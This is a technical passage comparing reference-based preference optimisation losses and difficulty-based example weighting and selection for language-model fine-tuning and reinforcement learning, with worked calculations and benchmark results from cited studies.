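Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In their example β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The model still finds the rejected response almost three times as probable as the preferred one, but the weight is only σ(−2), or 0.12. Their method, HyPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

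$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \max\{m_{\text{ref}}, 0\})\big).$$

The weight in the example becomes σ(1), or 0.73. Where the reference already agrees with the annotator, HyPO and DPO are identical.

The difference in weight becomes a much larger difference in training time. Take a single pair under gradient flow, with a margin whose gradient has length 1, as in Lin and Ie's calculation for single answers. The time DPO needs to bring the policy margin up to zero, in units of 1/β², is

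$$T = e^{\beta|m_{\text{ref}}|} + \beta|m_{\text{ref}}| - 1.$$

With the clipped margin, the time is roughly β|m_ref| + 1.

| β × reference margin | DPO loss at which the ranking changes | Time with DPO | Time with HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| −3 | 0.049 | 22 | 4.0 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 408 | 7.0 |

DPO's training time grows roughly in proportion to the β-th power of the odds the reference model gives against the preferred response, while HyPO's grows with the logarithm of those odds. The loss 1 − p and the log loss differ in the same way on an improbable answer.

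The example with β = 1 exaggerates how often this matters. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 when they compared HyPO directly with DPO. At that value, margins of −3 and −1 give both losses a weight of about 0.50, and the margins would have to be −300 and −100 to reproduce the weights of 0.12 and 0.73. Differences in length alone can produce large margins. If the preferred response is 150 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the log loss averages 0.7 per token in both, the reference margin is −105 even though the responses are equally probable per token. A negative reference margin therefore sometimes means only that the annotator preferred the longer response, not that the reference model made a confident error about its content.

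### How often DPO corrects a ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested how many rankings DPO changes in practice. They trained three models, the largest being Llama 2 7B, on pairs of responses that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest loss on held-out pairs, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs it initially misranked. Its training loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because margins grew on pairs it already ranked correctly.

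They also proved at what loss a pair's ranking changes (second column of the table above). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. When β times the reference margin is −3, the loss has to fall to 0.049 for the model to rank the pair correctly. When it is +3, the ranking stays correct even if the loss rises to 3. The average loss is therefore a poor indicator of how many pairs the model ranks correctly.

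Even perfect training would leave some rankings wrong. If a share a of many annotators prefers one response, Chen and colleagues show that the policy margin ends at

$$m = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

As with PriFT's frozen weights, this is the data multiplied by the prior, but the data term is now raised to the power 1/β. If three quarters of annotators agree and β is 0.1, the margin rises by 11, which is enough to make a reference margin of −5 positive but not one of −20.

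They used the formula to calculate an ideal ranking accuracy for four released chat models and compared it with the accuracy the models achieved. The models fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points. Gemma 7B had the smallest gap, ranking 54 per cent of pairs correctly against an ideal of 73, measured by average log-probability per token. Llama 2 7B Chat had the largest, ranking 40 per cent correctly against an ideal of 99, measured by total log-probability. These gaps probably overstate DPO's failings, because the ideal assumes perfect training on the test pairs themselves, and Llama 2 7B Chat was trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The results also depend heavily on the measure. All four models ranked 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly by total log-probability, which is worse than guessing, and 53 or 54 per cent by the average per token.

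The models in that study are old, but the problem persists with better ones. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs, with three versions of Llama 3 8B. Stronger versions ranked fewer pairs contrary to the annotators' labels, but about 45 per cent still had a negative margin under the strongest, which had already been through preference training. Yuan and colleagues used total log-probability, so length differences account for some of that figure too.

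### Removing the reference

The simplest remedy is to drop the reference, which does not appear when the trained model writes a response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the loss with

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^-) - \gamma\right),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target for how far apart the two should be. Dividing by length removes the handicap of longer responses. Without that division, the model learned to write longer and worse responses.

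With typical values of β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, a pair whose responses have the same average log-probability gets a weight of 0.77. The weight falls to 0.5 when the tokens of the preferred response are, on average, about 1.6 times as probable as those of the rejected one. SimPO's weight therefore depends only on the current gap in average log-probability, wherever the model started, whereas DPO's depends on how much the model has improved on the pair since training began.

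Meng and colleagues evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer text, was 15.1 per cent with DPO and 21.5 per cent with SimPO when training started from the base model. When training started from the instruction-tuned version, the rates were 26.8 per cent with DPO and 32.1 per cent with SimPO.

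Removing the reference model also removes the explicit limit on drift from the starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured only a small divergence, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, but warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training.

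### Pushing less on misranked pairs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, draw a different lesson from DPO's failure to correct rankings. If the model cannot learn those pairs anyway, they argue, training should concentrate on pairs it can already rank. They reverse the preference of the focal loss, which favours hard examples, and multiply the DPO loss by $s^\gamma$:

$$-s^\gamma \log s, \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

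Differentiating gives a weight of $s^\gamma(1-s)(1+\gamma\log s)$, compared with 1 − s for DPO. With the value of γ they used, 0.05, the weights are:

| Implied probability s | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| FocalPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.099 |

FocalPO changes DPO only mildly. It still gives more weight to a pair with s = 0.1 than to one with s = 0.5, and it differs substantially from DPO only when s is very small.

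On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 48.2 with DPO, 53.7 with SimPO and 54.7 with FocalPO. A base version of Mistral 7B scored 20.6, 21.5 and 22.5 after the same three kinds of training. Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite emphasis by multiplying the loss by 1 − s, which gave worse results than DPO. The two emphases weren't compared evenly, because this version used an exponent of 1 and FocalPO used 0.05. Multiplying by 1 − s cuts the weight of a pair with s = 0.9 to about a fifth of its weight in DPO, so the poor result may come from giving too little weight to pairs the model was learning well.

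### Pushing more on misranked pairs

Yuan and colleagues ran all these losses in one comparison. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Starting model | DPO | FocalPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 35.9 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
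| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The runs in the last column combine the clipped margin with two other changes. Yuan and colleagues also used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and required an extra margin of 10 on every pair. Starting from the base version of Llama 3 8B, the clip alone raised the score from DPO's 24.3 to 28.8. Adding the better reference raised it to 33.2, and adding the extra margin raised it to 34.7. Less than half of the total gain of 10.4 points therefore came from the clip. No run combines the better reference and the extra margin with an unclipped DPO loss, so it is unclear how much the clip adds once the reference is good.

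The clip also corrected fewer rankings than would be expected if weights fading too early were the main obstacle. The model ranked 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4 per cent after training with the clip alone. With β = 0.01 the weights fade slowly anyway, and a single pass at a low learning rate may not move the margins far enough. Adding an ordinary log loss on the preferred response to the DPO objective helped less than the clip, with a win rate of 26.1 per cent and 56.3 per cent of pairs ranked correctly.

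Models trained with HyPO gave better responses but were somewhat worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 74.8 before preference training, 73.5 after DPO, 71.3 after SimPO and 70.3 after HyPO. HyPO scored below DPO on this test for three of the four starting models, although its average over six benchmarks was higher for three of the four. FocalPO also scored below DPO on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' own tests of the same Llama model, with 72.6 against 75.4.

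*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) goes further than HyPO by adding a third response to each pair, the reference model's answer under greedy decoding. When the policy margin is negative, the loss also lowers the probability of this answer, and the penalty grows as the margin becomes more negative. With this penalty, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.0 for SimPO and 41.8 for DPO. The corresponding scores for Gemma 2 9B were 78.2, 73.1 and 66.9. The method assumes that the reference model's greedy answer contributes to the error whenever the policy ranks a pair differently from the annotator. Sun leaves open how to identify cases where that answer is good.

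### Why opposite remedies can both work

FocalPO and HyPO define a misranked pair differently, so their results do not contradict each other even though the methods look like opposites. Liu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding about pairs on which the model gives the rejected response a higher probability, but FocalPO's weight depends on s, which measures how much a pair's margin has changed since the start of training. Because s is 0.5 for every pair at the first step, FocalPO initially gives a pair with a reference margin of −300 the same weight as one with a margin of +300. It reduces the weight substantially only if training on other pairs later lowers a pair's margin well below its starting value. HyPO responds to the starting value itself, so a pair can easily be misranked in one sense and not in the other.

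The benchmark's judge also evaluates what the model writes rather than how it ranks the two responses in a training pair, and the model might never write either of them. Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through DPO training and found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference. As the model moved further away, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. A loss can therefore improve a model's writing without correcting many rankings, and correcting more of them can eventually make the writing worse.

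Scores for the same method differ between papers by as much as many of the reported gains. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, DPO scored about 40 in Meng and colleagues' tests and 48 in Liu and colleagues', while SimPO scored 44.7 and 53.7. This is probably because Liu and colleagues used preference labels from a stronger reward model, which Meng and colleagues also found to improve results considerably. If so, better labels helped about as much as a better loss. On the base version of Mistral 7B, DPO scored 15.1, 20.6 and 22.6 in the three papers, so FocalPO's lead of 1.9 points there is weak evidence by itself. Its lead over DPO on all four models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison is more convincing.

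### When the annotator is wrong

When a label is wrong, the reference model's disagreement with it is useful. If an annotator mistakenly marks Sydney as the better answer and the reference prefers Canberra, the reference margin is negative because the reference is right. DPO's fading weight then protects the correct ranking, while HyPO removes that protection.

A pair that many annotators have labelled is the simplest case to calculate. The table gives the final policy margin in favour of the better response when β is 1, and the last column is for DPO without the reference term.

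| Reference margin for the better response | Labels that favour it | DPO | HyPO | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 80% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| −3 | 80% | −1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| +3 | 20% | 1.6 | −1.1 | −1.4 |

When most labels are right, HyPO ranks the pair at least as well as DPO, and it corrects an error that DPO leaves in place. When most annotators share a mistake, DPO keeps the reference's correct ranking and the other two lose it. FocalPO ends within about 0.2 of DPO in every row. A smaller β weakens the reference's influence. At β = 0.1, the labels in the table would move DPO's margin by 14 instead of 1.4, so only a very confident reference could outweigh them.

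Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the margin can grow without limit under any of these losses, and the outcome depends on when training stops. For a pair where β times the reference margin is −3, the earlier calculation gives 22 units of time for DPO to change the ranking and 4 for HyPO. If training stops after 10 units, HyPO has corrected the reference's confident errors but has also adopted the annotators' mistakes, while DPO has done neither. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes generally reliable labels and may amplify noise when the reference is correct and the label is wrong, but they report no test of this.

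SimPO has the same weakness, because its weight approaches 1 as the model more strongly prefers the response that the annotator wrongly rejected. Sun's penalty could do further harm. If the annotator wrongly chose Sydney and the model's own answer is Canberra, the loss pushes Canberra down twice, once as the rejected response and once as the reference model's top answer.

FocalPO protects against wrong labels in a different way. Suppose one pair is labeled with Sydney as the capital of Australia and many similar pairs with Canberra. Training on the others lowers the margin of the wrong pair, so its s falls. At s = 0.1, DPO gives the wrong pair a weight of 0.90, and FocalPO with γ = 0.05 gives it 0.71, which is a small effect. The drop in s shows that the label conflicts with the rest of the data, which the starting model's confidence does not show. FocalPO would also slow learning from a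 correct label on an exception to a general pattern.

### Updating the reference during training

A developer can also change the reference model instead of the loss. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) presents TR-DPO, a method that updates the reference during training. A hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the current model after a set number of steps, while a soft update changes it more gradually by mixing in a fraction of the current weights.

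A hard update sets the two margins equal again, which returns every weight to 0.5. In the HyPO example, the weight had fallen to 0.12 when the margin reached −1, so an update would make the push about four times as strong. By the formula above, resetting the reference after each gain of 1 would raise the margin from −3 to zero in about 8 units of time instead of 22. Each reset also lets wrong labels push the model further in the wrong direction, and the loss no longer limits how far the model drifts from its original starting point.

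TR-DPO scored higher than DPO for all four models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. The gain was 7.5 points for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 1.4 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to models that interpret images, resetting the reference model at the end of each stage as the training pairs become harder.

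### Using a model that has already seen the pairs

Pre-DPO (Pan et al.) trains the starting model once with DPO or SimPO, keeps the result as the reference, and then trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the same pairs with DPO. The second run gives more weight, from its first step, to pairs that the first run could learn. With β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 40 in the first run starts with a weight of 0.88, and one whose margin fell by 20 starts with 0.27.

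These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before and after the second run:

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

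Extra training does not explain the gain. Two passes of ordinary DPO brought the two Llama models to 11.0 and 35.2, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3. Pan and colleagues also split the pairs into halves and trained the reference on either the same half as the new model or the other half. The reference trained on the same half was better in both cases, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. These small differences are weak evidence that the reference needs to be trained on the same pairs.

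Pre-DPO's weights combine the starting model's prior with what it learned from the whole dataset. A wrong label that contradicts many similar pairs will tend to have a low weight in the second run, as with FocalPO, but one that the first run fit will have a high weight. A correct label that contradicts an error the starting model makes with high confidence gains little from the procedure. If the first run barely changed the model's preference on that pair, the pair starts the second run with a weight near 0.5, while pairs that were easier to learn start well above that.

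### Combining several references

A developer might also use several models as references in the hope of combining their strengths. The existing method weights each reference in proportion to the absolute size of its margin on the pair. If two references have margins of 1 and −9, the second gets nine tenths of the weight. A more confident reference therefore gets more weight whether or not it agrees with the label.

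In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tried several alternatives to the existing weighting rule, including weights based on how accurately each reference ranks held-out pairs. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, using seven references with up to 14 billion parameters. Their weighting rules beat the existing one on a set of safety preferences. On UltraFeedback, the existing rule failed with numerical errors within five steps.

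DPO with a single reference did better still. On the safety data, six of the seven references each beat every combination when used alone, and on UltraFeedback only the accuracy-based weights matched them. The choice among those six made little difference. The test measured how well the small model ranked held-out pairs, not how well each reference preserved the model's other abilities. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the reference mainly keeps the model's text coherent, and that the preference pairs supply most of what the model learns.

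## Choosing and weighting examples by difficulty

In preference training, each pair gets a single weight that covers every token in both responses. Developers can also weight or select ordinary training examples as whole responses, according to their average loss. This average hides most of what happens at single tokens. Suppose a 300-token solution has 299 tokens with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.01, such as the conversion factor in MedCalc. Its average log loss is 0.066, compared with 0.051 if every token had probability 0.95. A method that favours easy examples therefore gives this solution nearly full weight. The conversion factor, or a misprinted number in its place, would keep nearly all of its push of 0.99, whereas DFT would cut that push to about 0.01.

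### Easy examples first, or hard ones

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, let the model's own loss decide which examples it trains on. Each example i has a loss $\ell_i$ and a switch $v_i$, which is 1 if training includes the example and 0 if not. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

$$\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i v_i$$

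over the switches and the model's weights together. Including an example adds its loss and subtracts 1/K, so the best choice is to include exactly the examples whose loss is below 1/K. The procedure alternates between choosing examples and fitting them, and divides K by 1.3 each round until it includes the whole dataset. With the log loss and K starting at 1, the first round requires a probability above 0.37. After one reduction of K the requirement falls to 0.27, and after five to 0.02.

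Kumar and colleagues used self-paced learning to try to keep training from getting stuck in poor solutions, a common problem with their models. They tested it on five tasks that involved finding a pattern in DNA sequences. On four of them, its test error was within about 0.6 points of the standard method's. On the fifth, where the standard method sometimes got stuck, self-paced learning's error was 4.6 points lower.

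If K never changes, self-paced learning amounts to capping every loss at 1/K. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (2018) proves more generally that self-paced learning minimises a concave, increasing function of the original loss. The power family does too. Since $p^\alpha = e^{-\alpha\ell}$, its loss is $(1 - e^{-\alpha\ell})/\alpha$, whose slope with respect to ℓ is the gate. The power family is therefore self-paced learning with a fixed K and a gradual cutoff. Kumar and colleagues instead lower K during training until every example gets full weight, including those with wrong labels, so the model's early confidence protects against wrong labels only temporarily.

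Hard-example mining trains on the examples with the highest loss, on the grounds that the model has most left to learn from them. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested it on CIFAR-10. At each step they computed the loss on a large random batch and trained on the tenth of the examples with the highest loss. With the original labels, the classifier reached 90 per cent accuracy, against 87 with random selection. When they gave each label a 10 per cent chance of being replaced at random, mining reached only 28 per cent and random selection 85. This is unsurprising, because once a model has learned the classes, the tenth of the data with the highest loss consists mostly of examples with wrong labels.

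### Weighting by the starting model's loss

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, favour easy examples in order to protect what the model already knows. Their method, FLOW, computes each example's loss under the starting model once and keeps the resulting weight throughout training:

$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i/\tau), \qquad \tau = \text{the median of the losses}.$$

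An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, one with half that loss gets 0.61, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. The formula solves the same minimisation problem as TALR's, but it weights whole examples and uses a frozen model.

Sanyal and colleagues trained two models on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 math problems and solutions. The general score below is the average score on tests of common sense, knowledge and programming. The weight penalty penalizes moving the model's weights away from their starting values. The averaged model's weights are the midpoint between the weights before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

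| Model | Method | General ability | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Untrained | 45.1 | 24.5 |
| | Log loss | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| | Weight penalty | 43.4 | 62.9 |
| | Averaged model | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| | FLOW | 44.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Untrained | 48.9 | 26.0 |
| | Log loss | 37.9 | 67.0 |
| | Weight penalty | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| | Averaged model | 47.5 | 57.0 |
| | FLOW | 47.4 | 65.6 |

FLOW prevented roughly nine tenths of the forgetting and lowered mathematical accuracy by about a point. The weight penalty, which doesn't take difficulty into account, prevented about three quarters of the forgetting and lowered accuracy even less, so weighting examples by difficulty is only a modest improvement over this older method.

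This was also a favourable test for FLOW, because a language model had produced MetaMathQA by rewriting the training problems of GSM8K and another benchmark. A few hard examples matter little in a set with so many versions of the same problems. On image classification, where the new tasks differed more from the old one, FLOW lost more accuracy on the new tasks. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.0 to 76.1 per cent with FLOW, compared with 36.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but its average accuracy on the new datasets was 86.3 per cent instead of 91.8.

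A theorem about linear models explains this drawback. In these models, an example has a high loss when its input points along the direction in which the old and new solutions differ, and FLOW gives such examples little weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated and τ is the median loss, the model learns along that direction about a fifth as fast as along others. It still reaches the new solution if training continues. FLOW therefore slows the learning of anything that contradicts the starting model, whether or not it is correct.

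### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Mindermann and colleagues' alternative to hard-example mining asks a different question about each example, namely how much training on it would improve predictions on other data. They set aside some data, the holdout set, and use Bayes' rule to avoid having to train on every candidate. The amount by which an example would raise the log-probability of the holdout labels equals the amount by which the holdout data would raise the log-probability of the example's own label. That second quantity is much easier to estimate. They train a reference model on the holdout set and compute the excess loss, which they call the reducible holdout loss (RHO-loss):

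$$\ell_{\text{current}} - \ell_{\text{reference}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{current}}}.$$

Here are four invented examples for a model that knows the capital of France, wrongly favours Sydney as the capital of Australia, and rightly favours Ottawa as the capital of Canada:

| Training label | p, current model | p, reference | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (right, already learned) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
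| Canberra (right, not yet learned) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Toronto (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| The mayor of a small town (right) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0 |

Self-paced learning would start with Paris, while hard-example mining would choose the mayor and then Toronto. Selecting by excess loss puts Canberra first, because other data support that label and the current model hasn't learned it yet. It rejects Toronto because other data don't make that label more probable. The mayor's name also gets no priority, because the holdout data don't help predict an isolated fact, so this measure can't distinguish a true one from noise.

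The method works only if the reference model contains information that the current model lacks. If the reference model were a copy of the starting model, every example would have an excess loss of zero at the first step. If the annotators of the holdout set also believed that Toronto is the capital of Canada, the reference model would give Toronto a high probability, and the method would favour examples that repeat the mistake.

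On CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent random labels, selection by excess loss reached 91 per cent accuracy. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million photographs of clothes with unreliable labels from the web, it reached 69 per cent after 2 passes, while random selection took 30. The reference model for that test was only 62 per cent accurate, but it only has to assign a high loss to wrong labels, which is easier than predicting the right ones. Computation fell by a factor of 2.7, less than the number of passes did, because the method evaluates ten candidates for each example it trains on.

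In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied excess loss to individual tokens during further pretraining on mathematical web pages. They first tracked each token's loss during ordinary training. The loss stayed low for about half of the tokens, fell markedly for 26 per cent, stayed high for 11 per cent and rose for 12 per cent. They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of selected mathematical text and used it to pick the 60 or 70 per cent of tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch. The average score on nine tests rose from 21.6 to 38.1 for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 55.8 to 66.2 for Mistral 7B.

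Much of that gain probably came from the reference model's training data, which included synthetic problems resembling the tests. When Lin, Gou and colleagues instead trained the small model's reference on the same web pages, and used its loss and entropy to filter out noisy tokens, the average score on six tests rose only from 21.5 to 24.8. The comparison is not exact, because the scoring rule changed as well. Still, selection seems to help most when the reference has been trained on examples of what the developer wants the model to learn.

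### Prompts that always fail

In reinforcement learning, the natural measure of a prompt's difficulty is its success rate, p, the chance that one attempt earns the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance is

$$p(1-p),$$

which is also the push of the loss 1 − p. The variance is 0.25 at a success rate of one half, 0.01 at one in a hundred, and zero if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Sampling makes the problem worse. With 16 attempts per prompt, a prompt with p = 0.01 produces only failures 85 per cent of the time, and GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task beyond the model's reach, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

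Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this result for any bounded reward. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to one prompt, the gradient of the average reward V satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla V \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where L is the length of the response and γ measures how strongly the logits react to the weights. The bound applies even when the average reward is far from its maximum. Since it concerns the exact gradient, drawing more samples only gives a better estimate of something tiny.

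Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could calculate the gradient exactly, to check that unlucky sampling was not the obstacle. Reinforcement learning still learned very slowly on inputs with little variation in reward, while training with the log loss fitted them quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that learning time grows at least as fast as 1/σ² with reinforcement learning but only as log(1/σ) with the log loss. Lin and Ie found the same contrast between 1 − p and the log loss.

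They also looked for the problem in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which the reward was low on average and barely varied between attempts. One was NarrativeQA, which consists of questions about passages of text. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its attempts were equally bad. Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus all gave lower rewards. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. A short supervised stage, with 1 per cent of the labelled examples and 40 per cent of the usual steps, was enough to get 96 per cent of that reward. Presumably the model mainly needed to learn that it should answer the question,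 which a few examples can show.

### Filtering prompts by success rate

One response to vanishing gradients is to filter out the prompts that produce them. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) sample 16 attempts at each prompt, keep the prompt only if its success rate lies between two limits, such as 0.25 and 0.75, and continue until the batch is full. Compared with unfiltered GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. It overtook unfiltered training in less than half as many updates, although every rejected prompt still requires 16 attempts.

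The filter has to be updated as the model learns. When Bae and colleagues filtered prompts only once, before training, using the 3-billion-parameter model's initial success rates, the model's average score was 26.3, the same as with no filtering.

Bae and colleagues support the preference for prompts of middling difficulty with a theorem about how far the best model for a prompt is from the starting model, given a penalty of strength β for moving away from the start. Their lower bound on the KL divergence between the two models is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the prompt's success rate, and it is highest at p = 0.5. The bound fails at p = 0.5 and β = 1, where it is 0.125 but their own formula for the divergence gives 0.120. The divergence doesn't always peak at p = 0.5 either. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it is 4.3 for a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 and 6.7 for one with a success rate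 of 0.1. A hard prompt can therefore change the model more in the end, even though learning from it starts more slowly. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, and the variance p(1 − p) is enough to explain why middling prompts give the fastest progress at any one moment.

That distinction may explain an apparently contrary result in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025), which compared ways of choosing a small training set for GRPO. Training on the tenth of examples that the starting model failed most often brought gains of up to 47 per cent, against 3 to 15 per cent for easy examples. Only models trained on the hard examples improved meaningfully on the 2025 AIME problems. Attempts at the hard examples kept producing a mixture of successes and failures throughout training, while the model soon answered the easy ones correctly every time. As the model improves,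 a prompt with a starting success rate of 0.1 has to pass through 0.5, whereas one that starts at 0.9 is already above it. Hard prompts are therefore more useful when the set is fixed. A filter that can draw new prompts at every step, as in Bae and colleagues' method, can always find some near 0.5.

### Rescuing prompts that never succeed

Neither approach helps with a prompt that the model never solves. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) used a task of finding a path through a graph to test methods that reward intermediate steps, encourage variety or assign credit more precisely. None worked when the starting model never produced a right answer. Adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm, and the model eventually solved the original version.

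Partial credit was more useful in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which covers programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved. Normally a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from and raised the rate of complete solutions above zero, though it stayed below 1 per cent. The paper therefore treats partial credit as a warm-up rather than a replacement for the full reward. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict with Prakash and Buvanesh's result. Partial credit helps only if the attempts that earn more of it are closer to a complete solution, and a path that starts well can still lead to a dead end.

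*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) follows hard prompts through training and finds that many stay unsolved for a long time and then abruptly become solvable. Lin and Ie's learning times predict this pattern when the initial success rate is tiny. The paper also finds that in failed attempts at prompts the model later solved, its uncertainty was concentrated early in the response, unlike in failed attempts at prompts it never solved. This suggests that a model undecided about how to begin can still find a better approach, while one that is sure of a wrong beginning keeps repeating it.

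### Facts the model does not know

For facts, the starting model's success rate can be measured before any training. Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2 each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact highly known if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and maybe known if it was right only sometimes. A weakly known fact appeared only when they sampled answers at random, and an unknown one never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time and tested it on other facts from all four. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

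| Training facts | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 |

Examples of medium difficulty worked best here too. Models trained on maybe known facts did as well on highly known test questions as models trained on highly known facts, and they did better on maybe known questions, scoring 69.9 per cent against 60.1. Favouring the easiest examples, as FLOW does, would therefore miss some of what fine-tuning can teach a model about using its existing knowledge.

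Unknown facts did their damage late. Gekhman and colleagues fitted test accuracy with a simple formula,

$$36.9 + 7.3\,a - 8.3\,b,$$

where a and b are the shares of the dataset that consist of known and unknown facts the model has already learned. With a dataset split evenly between the two, learning only the known half gives a predicted accuracy of 40.6 per cent, and learning everything gives 36.4. Because the model learned the known facts much faster, stopping at the right moment worked almost as well as removing the unknown facts beforehand. With 50 passes over unknown facts alone, accuracy on highly known test questions fell to 55.8 per cent, compared with 95.6 at the best stopping point.

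Both remedies protect what the model already knows by keeping it from learning new facts. That is sensible if the developer only wants to teach the model an answer format, but filtering out new facts defeats the purpose of training meant to teach them. The four categories measure only whether the model can produce the label, so a familiar question with a wrong label usually counts as unknown.

### Difficult preference pairs

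Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled preference pairs are too hard for a given model and make it worse. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on each half and compute its loss on the other. They repeat this with three different splits and average the results. The resulting difficulty ranking is stable across models and random seeds. It also differs from the starting model's own ranking, which HyPO uses. A pair that the starting model misranks counts as easy if training on other pairs leads the model to rank it correctly.

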